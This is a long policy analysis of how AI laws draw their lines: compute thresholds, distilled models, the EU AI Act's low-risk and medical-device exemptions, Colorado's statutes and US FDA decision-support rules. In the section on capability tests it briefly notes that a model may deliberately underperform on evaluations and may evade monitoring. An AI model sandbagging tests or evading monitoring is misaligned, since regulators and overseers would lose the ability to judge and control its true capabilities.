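The student model is far below the California threshold however its compute is counted. In the EU, whether it exceeds the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations depends on which compute the developer must include. Recital 111 of the AI Act mentions synthetic data generation as part of training compute, and including it would put this student just over the threshold. The recital does not mention the compute used to train the teacher model, which is usually the largest part of the total. If the developer used fewer tokens, the student would fall below the threshold, and it would count as a systemic-risk model only if the Commission designated it on other grounds.

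New York's legislature recognized this problem, and the original RAISE Act also covered models made through "knowledge distillation", defined as using a larger model or its output to train a smaller one with similar capabilities. The clause applied if the larger model was a frontier model and the smaller model's compute cost more than $5 million. In the example, training the smaller model would cost about $4 million and generating the text another $14 million, so coverage would depend on whether the cost of generating the text counted.

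The clause on distilled models was dropped in negotiations with Hochul. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version excludes these models from the definition of a frontier model. There were reasonable objections to the clause: companies distil many modest models to cut running costs or to fit them on a phone, and "similar capabilities" is a vague test. The original duties also applied only to developers that had spent over $100 million on compute for frontier models, so a small firm that distilled a competitor's model would have been exempt anyway.

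Without the clause, a company could keep a frontier model for internal use and sell only smaller models distilled from it. California would still receive summaries of the risks from the frontier model's internal use, but the company would not have to publish a report on that model, because it was never released, or on the distilled models, because they are too small.

### Federal drafts in 2026

Federal legislators have disagreed about how strict the duties should be and where to draw the line. In the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan have proposed the FRONTIER Act. On 7 October 2026 Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published six principles for regulating frontier AI. They include mandatory safety standards, continuous independent testing and accountability for developers (Stiffler, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point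 plan to regulate frontier AI*). A bill based on these principles would need to define precisely which models and companies it covers. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) emphasises the role of federal testers, who could make a definition based on capability more practical.

Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which the press published that month. It classifies models above 10^25 operations as frontier models, so it would cover the example model that California and New York exempt. But Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, considers it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thinks it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent. If the bill's duties are that weak, its low threshold is of little use.

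David Sacks, an investor who has served as President Trump's AI adviser, attacked the 10^25 threshold for a different reason. He said the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). A training run of that size already costs about as much as a start-up might raise in one funding round, and Kumar and Manning's forecast also supports his claim. But Anthropic's later disclosure weakens the case for a higher threshold, since 10^26 would leave out most of the company's new models. Lighter duties for companies with little revenue would answer much of Sacks's objection without exempting those models.

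A federal threshold could also replace state thresholds. Londono (2026) argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that Congress should pass a single law that overrides state rules, because differing state rules are costly and confusing. If Congress did so and set the threshold too high, California could no longer correct the mistake by setting a lower one.

### What could replace compute

The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) describes the difficulty of drawing a line that covers dangerous models but leaves out harmless ones. A moving compute threshold might help. Kumar and Manning considered a rule that would cover every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest training run to date, and forecast that it would capture a steady 14 to 16 models a year. However, regulators would need to know how much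 compute the largest run used, which companies usually keep secret. A model could also become exempt when a competitor trained a bigger one, even though the exempted model was as dangerous as before.

In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies use pretraining loss to set shared limits on their own development. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. A law could use it as a threshold, and unlike compute it would reflect better algorithms. But it does not capture the gains from reinforcement learning. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) summarises Kaplan's data, in which three Claude Sonnet models with almost identical loss scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's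 149. Kaplan warns that a limit on loss alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may bring its own safety problems.

Capability tests come closest to measuring what legislators care about. Anthropic proposes combining tests of finished models with evidence on whether they can evade monitoring and how much AI contributes to building their successors. Independent evaluators would have access to the companies' internal processes. But a developer could not be sure before training whether a law with a capability threshold would apply, because it knows its compute budget in advance but learns a model's abilities only afterwards. Results also depend on the tools that testers give the model, and a model may deliberately underperform. Ho and colleagues found that most benchmarks become too easy within years or even months. Their common scale helps to compare models over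 time, but it measures general ability, which is an imperfect guide to danger.

Requiring every small developer to run such tests to prove that it was exempt would defeat the purpose of a threshold. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) therefore recommends using compute as a first filter to identify models that deserve scrutiny, and then using evaluations to determine which safety measures they need. This is a better use of compute than California's, which relies on the same number for both steps. It works only if the threshold is low enough, and December's disclosure shows that 10^26 operations is too high.

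Legislators could instead regulate the company as a whole once it spent, say, $1 billion a year on AI research. That would cover distilled models, efficient models and internal use, and it would remove any reason to keep a training run just under a threshold. But it would miss a small company that made a dangerous model cheaply, and a large company might have duties for harmless products. The California working group was also sceptical of general thresholds based on the developer alone. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, still lists which companies the law should cover among the early decisions that will shape its effect for years.

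California could fix much of the problem with a smaller change. A large frontier developer's duties could extend to any of its models that performed about as well as its frontier models on agreed tests, however much compute they used. The companies already run such tests, so the extra cost would be low. The change would end the exemption for Anthropic's most capable smaller models but keep it for start-ups and universities below the threshold. An efficient newcomer that had never trained a frontier model would still be exempt, so the state would also need a power like the Commission's to designate individual models.

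## Exemptions for low-risk uses

Unlike a compute threshold, the EU AI Act's exemption for low-risk uses depends on what people do with a model. The Act lists eight sensitive areas, including employment, education, public benefits and policing, and the uses within each that make an AI system high-risk. Under Article 6(3), a provider can treat a system with one of those uses as not high-risk if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. For example, a program that files job applications by vacancy has far less influence on who gets hired than one that ranks the applicants.

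The exemption does not extend to AI that is high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device.

### Four conditions

A system must meet at least one of four conditions to qualify. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples of systems that could qualify and systems that would not.

| Condition | Could qualify | Would not qualify |
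|---|---|---|
| A narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Labelling the documents in a visa file "useful" or "less useful" |
| Improving the result of finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a completed decision | Checking a decision and offering a substantially different one |
| Detecting decision-making patterns | Comparing completed benefit checks with earlier ones, so that a person can review the deviations | Inferring criteria from past decisions and proposing a new assessment |
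| A preparatory task | Finding the legal provisions that a benefits officer needs | Recommending whether to grant a particular application |

The Commission published this draft on 19 May 2026. It had been due by 2 February, according to *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026). The Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year (EU AI Regulation Decoded, *Draft High-Risk Guidelines*, 2026), though neither version binds the courts.

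Under the Commission's reading of Article 6(3), a system that meets one of the conditions is exempt even if some risk remains, and nobody has to assess the risk separately. But the Commission wants the conditions interpreted narrowly, so that no exempt system "materially" influences the outcome of a decision. Most borderline cases will probably depend on how that word is interpreted. For instance, software that returns incomplete forms to applicants may qualify as procedural, although a wrongly returned form could make someone miss a deadline.

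The third condition allows AI the largest role, because its output can lead an official to reverse a decision. The Commission therefore requires the official to finish the assessment before the system analyses it, and the system may only compare it with earlier assessments. Before anyone changes the result, a person must review the case properly, including the evidence that the first official considered.

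Adding a human reviewer is not enough to exempt any other kind of system. Software that scores loan applicants is high-risk even if a bank employee approves every score, because human oversight is a requirement for high-risk systems and so cannot exempt them. A provider also cannot gain an exemption by dividing a product into parts that each perform a narrow task. The Commission would assess the parts together if their combined output influences a decision about a person. It applies the same rule to agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out a series of linked actions by themselves.

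### Why profiling rules out most of the important cases

A system with a listed use is always high-risk if it profiles people, even if it meets one of the four conditions. The Act uses the definition of profiling in EU data protection law, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as health, reliability, financial situation or performance at work. Simply grouping people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, because it involves no judgment or prediction. A customs system that assesses the risk of a shipment from its route and container number does not profile anyone.

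This rule excludes from the exemption most of the systems that worried the Act's critics. Software that ranks job applicants, predicts reoffending or scores a person's creditworthiness evaluates individuals by design, so its provider can't obtain the exemption by arguing that the task is narrow.

The rule also protects the people who make the decisions. In one of the European Commission's examples, an employer uses AI to find recruitment decisions that depart from company policy. This use would normally meet the third condition, but the system also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, so it profiles them and loses the exemption.

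This example is hard to reconcile with the Act's preamble, which illustrates the third condition with a system that finds anomalies in a teacher's grading. A report that one teacher marks more harshly than the others comes close to evaluating that teacher's work. The Commission avoids this problem in its benefits example by specifying that the system does not evaluate staff performance. A school could do the same by checking for inconsistent marks across a department without naming teachers, though the results would be less useful.

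### Self-assessment and the public register

The provider decides whether its system qualifies, without needing a regulator's approval. Unlike a laboratory that relies on the research exemptions, it must write an assessment before release, stating the system's intended purpose, the listed use that would otherwise make it high-risk, the condition it meets and why, and why it does not involve profiling. The authorities can ask for this assessment at any time. The provider must also register the system in an EU database.

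If a system is exempt, the high-risk duties do not apply to its provider or to the organisations that use it. An employer need not tell its workers about the system under those rules, and a rejected applicant cannot use the Act's right to an explanation of decisions based on high-risk AI. The Act's bans, its transparency rules for chatbots, and EU data protection law still apply.

National authorities can re-examine a system and order the provider to comply with the high-risk rules. They can also fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid those rules. The Act sets no date for the provider to repeat its assessment, which is a weakness for software that changes every few weeks. If an update to a document-sorting tool adds a "best match" label, the tool no longer qualifies for the exemption, but its database entry stays the same unless the provider corrects it. The Commission can change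 the four conditions through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation.

In November 2025, as part of the Digital Omnibus, the Commission proposed to abolish registration for exempt systems and keep only the written assessment. The EU's data protection authorities objected that this would reduce accountability and tempt providers to claim the exemption wrongly. In the final text, the European Union kept registration as "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but providers no longer have to summarise their grounds for the exemption or list the member states where the system is available in the registration form.

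After the first deletion, a journalist or a trade union can still look up which condition a provider claims, but can no longer read the reasoning behind the claim. Only an authority can ask for that reasoning, and it needs some reason to ask. Since the provider must write the full assessment anyway, publishing a short summary would have added very little work. Outsiders cannot see the entries for policing, migration and border control at all, because these go into a section reserved for the authorities.

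### How the exemption entered the Act

The Commission's original 2021 proposal treated every system with a listed use as high-risk. Member state governments wanted to exclude systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision. The European Parliament wanted the test to be whether a system posed a significant risk. It would also have required providers to notify a national authority, which could object within three months. In late 2023, negotiators settled on the four conditions and self-assessment.

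More than a hundred civil society organisations, including EDRi, had asked them that September to delete the exemption, arguing that it let companies decide whether the law's main duties applied to them. The Parliament's legal service also criticised a draft of the conditions, partly because they would create legal uncertainty. The ban on exempting systems that profile people and the duty to register addressed some of these objections, but the final law left out the three-month check by an authority.

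Yusifli, a doctoral researcher, examines this history in a chapter on labour rights and finds that the final text contains useful safeguards but leaves several problems. One is that the Act treats AI at work as a product safety issue and does little about the unequal power of employers and workers. Yusifli recommends separate rules for the workplace. The argument is strongest for exempt systems, because employees may never learn that their employer uses one.

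### How clearly companies can classify their systems

Self-assessment works only if providers can tell whether their systems are high-risk or low-risk. The best-known evidence comes from *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), in which appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in business, classified 106 systems used in company functions such as human resources.

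| Result | Share of systems |
|---|---|
| High-risk | 18% |
| Low-risk | 42% |
| Unclear | 40% |

The share of high-risk systems in the sample could therefore be anywhere from 18 to 58 percent, or roughly 19 to 61 systems. The appliedAI study discusses unclear cases in critical infrastructure, employment and law enforcement.

These figures are a poor guide to how companies will fare from 2027. The study appeared in March 2023, when the Commission, the Parliament and the governments each had a different text and had not agreed on the four conditions. The final Act and the draft guidelines have probably settled some of the 40 percent of cases that were unclear. But specialists did the classifying, and a small software company without a lawyer might well have been unsure more often. The sample also came from a library of business examples, so the percentages do not describe the European market.

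appliedAI's sister institute has continued the work. The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database* (2024) had grown to 641 systems by September 2024. For a later study, *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, the institute classified the riskiest use at each of 628 German AI start-ups, with a language model doing part of the work and people checking the results. It calls this the largest study of its kind since the Act entered into force. Such a study can show which industries will carry most of the burden, but the start-ups did not classify themselves, so it cannot show how often providers get the answer wrong.

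Evidence on that question will not be available before December 2027, when Article 6(3) starts to apply along with the high-risk rules. The authorities could then take a random sample of registered exemptions, request the assessments and publish the error rate. This would cost little and would show whether providers mostly use the exemption for harmless software or mostly rely on overly optimistic readings of the law.

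### A general-purpose assistant used for hiring

Suppose a company sells an AI assistant that drafts and summarises text and answers questions on almost any subject. A customer could paste in fifty CVs and ask for the best five. Whether this possible use makes the assistant high-risk depends on its intended purpose, which the company itself states.

In its draft guidelines, the European Commission interprets vague statements against the provider. If the company presents the assistant as suitable for a broad range of tasks and does not consistently exclude high-risk ones, those uses count as intended, especially where they are feasible and easy to foresee. A sentence in the terms of service is not enough if the company's website also offers a template for screening candidates. The company has to state the exclusion clearly and specifically in all its materials.

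A provider that never mentioned hiring could challenge this interpretation by arguing that it never intended its product for hiring, since the Act treats reasonably foreseeable misuse as separate from the intended purpose. But a provider that advertises an assistant for every office task has arguably specified hiring, and a court that accepted the provider's argument would reward providers for describing their products as vaguely as possible.

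Suppose the company excludes hiring everywhere, and a recruitment agency uses the assistant to rank applicants anyway. Under Article 25(1), anyone who modifies a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The agency would need a risk management system, technical documentation and a conformity assessment for a product it did not build. The exemption in Article 6(3) would not apply, because ranking applicants is profiling.

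The original provider normally has to help in this situation. Under the European Union's Digital Omnibus, it must supply technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing, and it can be fined for refusing. However, none of this applies if the original provider "clearly specified" that customers must not turn the system into a high-risk one. The sentence that kept the assistant out of the high-risk category therefore also frees the company from helping the agency. Article 25 also requires a written agreement with suppliers, but a company that has forbidden the use is unlikely to sign one.

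This allocation of duties is fair to the assistant's provider, which did not choose this use, but it leaves the agency with duties it probably cannot fulfil, such as documenting how someone else trained the model. A careful agency would instead buy a product made for recruitment, which is presumably what legislators wanted. If an agency kept using the assistant anyway, the authorities would be unlikely to notice, because neither company would have registered anything. It is also unclear whether a single recruiter who pastes in CVs on one occasion has "modified" the assistant's intended purpose. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25 that may answer this.

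A developer can legitimately use the Article 6(3) exemption by building a narrow product around a general-purpose model. A product that only finds duplicate job applications could qualify even though the model inside it could also rank the applicants. The exemption covers the finished system, so the model's provider still has its own duties. The product would lose the exemption if the developer added an open text box that let users ask the model for anything else, unless the developer credibly excluded the high-risk uses.

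### Colorado's version before and after 2026

Colorado copied part of the EU's exemption into its AI Act of 2024, the first broad US state law on high-risk AI. The act regulated systems that made, or were a substantial factor in, "consequential" decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) excluded systems intended to perform a "narrow procedural task" or to detect decision-making patterns without replacing human judgment. A Senate committee amendment (2024) had also listed the EU's condition for systems that improve finished human work, but the enacted text omitted it.

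The act never took effect. A federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026, as Scace (2026) reports in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May, a few weeks before the old act was due to start on 30 June. The new law starts on 1 January 2027 unless a pending challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

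The phrase "narrow procedural tasks" survives in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), but with conditions attached.

| | 2024 act | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| What is exempt | A system intended to perform a narrow procedural task | Narrow procedural tasks and data processing that neither generate a prediction or inference about a consumer nor materially influence a consequential decision |
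| What matters most | The system's intended task | What the system produces and how it affects the decision |
| Status | Repealed before it took effect | Due to start on 1 January 2027 |

The 2026 wording is better than the 2024 text, under which a developer could have called almost any single step in a hiring process narrow and procedural. The new text excludes any task that involves a prediction or inference about a person, which brings it close to the EU's rule on profiling. It also defines "materially influence" to mean that the output must be more than a minimal factor in the decision and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people.

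But the 2026 law also has many exemptions broader than this clause. It exempts low-stakes or routine decisions, such as scheduling, customer service triage and classroom personalisation, if they do not materially influence access to a job or service. It also exempts advertising, fraud prevention, cybersecurity and tools that a person uses solely to summarise, translate or organise information for human review. EPIC, a US privacy group, objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that many of the industries likely to use such technology for important decisions are exempt. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, so individuals cannot sue.

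The exemption for summaries could matter a lot in hiring. If an AI tool reduces each CV to three sentences and omits one applicant's most relevant job, the recruiter may reject that applicant even though the tool never scored or ranked anyone. Colorado's wording appears to exempt the tool. In the EU, its provider would find it harder to claim an exemption, because the tool determines what the recruiter sees, and any comment on the applicant's suitability would be profiling.

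Human review may also carry more weight in Colorado. ZwillGen, a US law firm, suggests that a system might not "materially influence" a decision if a person checks every output along with the underlying information and makes an independent judgment. The firm cautions that this depends on how the review works in practice. A company would struggle to show independent judgment if, for example, it asked its recruiters to check 400 rankings an hour.

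Colorado's law addresses general-purpose chatbots more explicitly than the EU's does. It exempts a chatbot if nobody markets, configures or intends it for consequential decisions and its acceptable use policy prohibits such use. If an employer ranks applicants with the chatbot anyway, the exemption probably ends, because the employer intends it for a consequential decision. The employer would then be a deployer and would have to tell applicants about the technology, explain a rejection within 30 days and offer human review where commercially reasonable. The employer would not take on the developer's duties merely by using the chatbot.

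An employer is much more likely to manage these duties than the full set of provider duties the recruitment agency would face in the EU. The applicant might still get an explanation with little detail, since the chatbot's developer owes the employer no documentation for a use it never offered. Colorado also doesn't require companies to register an exemption or write down their reasons for claiming it. The attorney general would have to learn about a wrongly exempt system from a complaint, and an applicant who never received a notice would have little reason to complain.

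## Exemptions for health care and medical devices

The EU's exemption for low-risk uses does not extend to AI in medical devices, so device manufacturers have sought relief on the grounds that their products are already regulated for safety. For example, a program that reads X-rays must meet the Medical Devices Regulation of 2017 in the EU and satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the United States. Manufacturers argue that a second set of rules adds cost and delay without making patients safer.

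That argument holds only if the existing regulator covers the product and the regulator's rules address AI risks such as unrepresentative training data or doctors who trust the software too readily. The dispute in the EU is mostly about the rules, while coverage is the larger problem in the United States because Congress removed much medical software from the FDA's authority in 2016.

### How a medical device becomes high-risk in the EU

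Article 6(1) of the AI Act classifies an AI system as high-risk if it meets two conditions. The system must be a product covered by one of the laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product. That law must also require an outside body to assess the product before sale.

Whether a medical device meets the second condition depends on its risk class. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which would revise EU device law, describes four classes, from low risk (class I) to high risk (class III). Manufacturers certify most class I devices themselves. Devices in higher classes need a certificate from a notified body, a testing organisation that a member state has designated. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment normally falls in class IIa or above, so a program that looks for lung cancer is high-risk under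 the AI Act. An app that calculates a user's fertile days is usually in class I and therefore not high-risk.

The Digital Omnibus's narrower definition of "safety component" helps only AI that is part of a larger product, such as appointment software built into a scanner. It doesn't affect a diagnostic program, which is itself the product.

Hospitals that build AI for their own patients may have another way to avoid the high-risk duties. Device law lets a health institution make and use its own devices without a notified body if no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs. Article 6(1) then appears not to apply, because device law requires no outside assessment. A lung cancer system that a hospital's research unit introduces into routine care does not qualify for the Act's research exemption, but it might avoid the high-risk duties this way.

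### Section A and Section B

Annex I of the AI Act has two lists of product laws. The Act treats a high-risk system very differently depending on which list includes the law that covers its product.

| | Section A | Section B |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Medical devices, toys, lifts | Cars, aircraft and, since July 2026, machinery |
| The Act's high-risk requirements | Apply directly | Apply only through the sector's own law |
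| Assessment before sale | Covers the sector's requirements and the AI Act's together | Covers the sector's requirements |
| Duties of hospitals and other deployers | Apply directly | Apply only if the sector's law contains them |

Under the European Union's amended Article 2(2), only a few of the Act's articles apply to high-risk systems in Section B. These articles set the rules for classifying systems, let member states permit real-world tests, and require the Commission to consider the Act's requirements when it writes rules for the sector. Until the Commission writes those rules, the manufacturer has no high-risk requirements to meet beyond the sector's existing ones.

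Read literally, Article 2(2) also exempts these systems from the Act's bans and transparency duties, but does not exempt less risky products in the same sector. If medical devices were in Section B, a class III chatbot might not have to tell patients that it was a machine, even though a class I chatbot would. Legislators are unlikely to have wanted that result, and they could prevent it by adding one more cross-reference.

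### The attempt to move medical devices

On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed moving the regulations on medical devices and in vitro diagnostics (laboratory tests such as those for influenza or gene mutations) from Section A to Section B. The law firm Gleiss Lutz concludes that the AI Act's substantive requirements for high-risk systems would then no longer apply to these products. The Commission could later add requirements to device law, and in doing so would have to "take into account" those in the AI Act.

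The case for the reform is based on cost. *Medical devices* (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026), a summary from the European Parliament's research service, reports that an evaluation of EU device law found unnecessary costs, administrative bottlenecks and delays in patients' access to devices. Small and medium-sized firms make up about 90 percent of the industry, and the European Commission warns that burdensome requirements may lead them to withdraw devices or launch them late.

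But these findings concern device law itself. The AI Act's high-risk duties have not yet started for any device, so the evaluation could not measure their costs. The findings are also a reason to hesitate before relying more heavily on device law. Only 51 notified bodies can certify medical devices and 19 can certify in vitro diagnostics, and the EU has repeatedly extended device law's deadlines, partly because these bodies lacked capacity.

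Legislators first voted on the move as part of the Digital Omnibus. In March 2026 the Parliament wanted to transfer every law in Section A to Section B, according to IPN's *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI”* (2026). The member states wanted both sets of rules to keep applying to devices, and their position prevailed in the deal of 7 May. Only machinery moved to Section B, after what MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) calls "sustained pressure from Germany". Medical devices therefore remain in Section A, and their high-risk duties are due to start on 2 August 2028.

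The Commission's plan is still under consideration in the revision of device law. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee voted on 3 December 2026 to keep most of the proposal, with some changes. TÜV-Verband, the association of German testing bodies, responded by warning about exemptions from the AI Act, so the committee evidently did not remove them. The member states adopted their position on 8 December, and TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte* criticises that text too for lowering AI safety requirements. Parliament and the member states still have to negotiate a final law, and the earlier deal shows that a vote in Parliament does not settle the outcome.

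The Digital Omnibus already contains a more careful remedy for duplication. Under the new Article 2(13), the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 which of the Act's duties it will limit for Section A products. It may limit a duty only where the sector's law protects people at least as well, and only if overall protection does not fall. The Act's requirements therefore stay in place until the Commission has identified a duplicate, whereas Section B removes them first and lets the Commission restore what it thinks necessary. If the Commission is late, Article 2(13) leaves manufacturers with too much paperwork, which is easier to correct than the inadequate protection patients would have under Section B.

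### Manufacturers, doctors and testing bodies

MedTech Europe, which represents manufacturers, argues that device law already sets rigorous requirements and that adding the AI Act "does not raise the bar". It wants a single route to market. Its *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* (2026) maintains that the Parliament's March position did not delete or weaken the high-risk requirements for medical technology.

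Manufacturers have to satisfy two sets of requirements but can do so through one assessment, so the complaint about two routes is only partly right. Under the amended Article 43, a manufacturer of a Section A product follows the assessment procedure in device law, and the notified body checks the AI Act's requirements as part of it. Device regulators and the EU's AI Board issued joint guidance in 2025 that treats the two laws as complementary and encourages manufacturers to combine their documentation. The notified bodies need a designation under the AI Act, for which they must apply by 28 January 2028. That deadline falls about six months before the duties start, so manufacturers are more likely to face a shortage of qualified assessors than to need a second certificate.

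The German Medical Association (2026) supports the aim of cheaper and faster approvals but objects that device law has no concept of a deployer. Under Article 26 of the AI Act, a hospital that uses a high-risk system must assign people to oversee it, control the input data where it can, and monitor the system and report problems. A move to Section B would remove those duties, and nothing in device law would replace them. Article 2(13) avoids this gap because it does not let the Commission limit the Article 26 duties.

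The German Medical Association also wants device law to require human oversight, since doctors remain responsible for the whole diagnosis and treatment. The phrase "take into account" would let the Commission adopt something weaker. If legislators insist on the move, the association asks that it take effect only after the replacement rules do. This request is modest, and the manufacturers' own argument supports it. If device law is to provide the same protection, patients lose nothing by waiting until it does.

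The same proposal would no longer require manufacturers to hold enough financial cover for liability claims. The EU introduced that requirement after the scandal over faulty PIP breast implants, in which insurance required by French law compensated patients in France but not elsewhere. The doctors argue that patients need stronger compensation when checks before sale are weaker, but the proposal weakens both.

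Civil society groups make a commercial argument as well as a safety one. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) argues that medical AI will not be adopted unless people trust it to be safe and reliable. TÜV-Verband warns that fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Its members earn money from these checks and MedTech Europe's members save money without them, so neither group is a neutral judge of how many are needed. The doctors' objection is stronger because it identifies specific duties that would disappear.

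### The US exemption for decision support

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act, so medical AI faces the FDA or, quite often, no federal safety regulator at all. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress removed several kinds of software from the legal definition of a medical device. One of them is clinical decision support, software that helps health professionals decide how to treat a patient. It is exempt if it meets all four of these conditions:

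- It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests and sensors.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as patient records or clinical guidelines.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not have to rely primarily on the software.

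A program that reads a patient's record and suggests a drug, with links to the relevant guideline, can qualify for the exemption, but one that looks for tumours in a scan cannot, however well its results are explained. The developer judges whether its product meets the conditions and doesn't have to file anything. The FDA can bring a particular function back under its authority if it finds that the function is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences, but it must first give notice and invite comments.

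Congress wrote the fourth condition before large language models existed. A doctor can check a guideline that a model cites, but the model's stated reasons may not be what produced the recommendation. The condition also assumes that the doctor has time to check. In a crowded clinic, a doctor may approve recommendations from software that qualifies for the exemption as quickly as those from software that gives no reasons.

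On 6 January 2026 the FDA relaxed its guidance on the exemption. The 2022 version expected software to offer a list of options rather than one answer. The FDA now does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Developers therefore don't need to add bad options to a list to escape regulation. But the developer is the first to judge whether only one option is appropriate, and a doctor who sees one answer has less reason to look for another. Because the change is enforcement policy, the FDA can reverse it without Congress.

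There is some evidence that decision support of this kind helps. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) studied 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi, where a tool built on an OpenAI model reviewed clinicians' notes and warned them of possible mistakes. Independent doctors judged that clinicians with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors than colleagues without it. OpenAI took part in the study, and the clinics worked hard to get staff to use the tool, so a hospital that merely bought one might gain less. The result still supports keeping such tools easy to introduce.

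Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to create a separate framework for AI that academic medical centres develop and use themselves, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. He argues that such systems should be neither regulated as commercial devices nor left unregulated. The EU's rule for in-house devices addresses the same problem, since rules about mass-produced goods are poorly suited to a hospital that adapts a model for its own wards.

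### Wellness products

The Cures Act also excludes software for maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle, if it is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. A step counter qualifies easily, but a wristband that estimates blood pressure is harder to classify.

In July 2025 the FDA sent a warning letter to Whoop, which sells a wristband that estimates blood pressure. Whoop described the blood pressure feature as a wellness tool, but the FDA considered it an unauthorised medical device because estimating blood pressure is inherently associated with diagnosing hypertension. On this reasoning, a product's function can outweigh its maker's description of it.

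The FDA's wellness guidance of January 2026 again gives more weight to how the maker describes a product. A non-invasive product that estimates blood pressure, blood glucose or oxygen saturation may now count as a wellness product if its maker intends the readings solely for wellness and does not present them as a diagnosis or a substitute for an authorised device. The same sensor can therefore fall inside or outside device law depending on how its maker describes the readings, and a user with dangerously high readings may not notice the difference.

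### State laws that exempt health care and state laws that regulate it

Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which never took effect, contained several exemptions for health care. It excluded systems that a federal agency such as the FDA had approved or cleared, and research to support an application for approval. It also excluded health providers and insurers covered by the federal privacy law HIPAA when they gave AI-generated recommendations that needed a health professional to carry them out, provided the recommendations were "not considered to be high risk". Because most of the act's duties applied only to high-risk systems, that last condition left the exemption with little effect.

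The exclusion for FDA-cleared systems shows where the argument that existing regulation is enough can fail. The FDA mainly examines whether a device is safe and effective for its stated use, while Colorado's act was about discrimination. A cleared device could work well on average and still serve some patients worse, and much hospital software never reaches the FDA. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined a widely used program that chose patients for extra care by predicting their costs as a substitute for need. Because hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, the program chose too few Black patients. Correcting this would have raised their share of those chosen from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

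Other states have regulated health AI specifically, mostly in mental health. Illinois passed a law in August 2025 that forbids anyone to offer therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for administrative work, but they may not let it communicate with clients as a therapist would or make treatment decisions on its own. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000. The law exempts self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy, so how a company describes its product matters here too.

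Utah's 2025 law requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are AI and restricts what suppliers may do with users' health information. It covers a chatbot if the supplier presents it as providing therapy, or if a reasonable person would believe it can provide therapy. The second test is valuable because suppliers can't avoid it by putting a disclaimer in the terms of service. California's AB 489, in effect since January 2026, prohibits AI products from using titles or phrases that falsely imply that a licensed health professional is giving the advice. A chatbot that gives bad advice still complies with AB 489 if it is open about being a machine.

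### A chatbot that its maker says is not a medical device

People already use general-purpose chatbots for medical advice. OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health and wellness. That month it launched ChatGPT Health, a separate part of the product where users can connect their medical records and fitness apps. OpenAI says the product is intended to support medical care, not to diagnose or treat patients. At launch, the company did not offer it in the EU, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

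Which rules apply depends largely on what the manufacturer says the product is for. EU device law relies only on this declared purpose, which includes what the manufacturer says in advertising (Manis, 2026, *Dispositivi medici che utilizzano l'intelligenza artificiale*). If the company consistently presents the chatbot as a source of general information, it is not a medical device, even if millions of people use it to diagnose themselves.

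| Product | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|
| General chatbot with no medical claims | Not a device; rules for general-purpose models and chatbot transparency apply | Probably not a device; consumer protection and some state laws apply |
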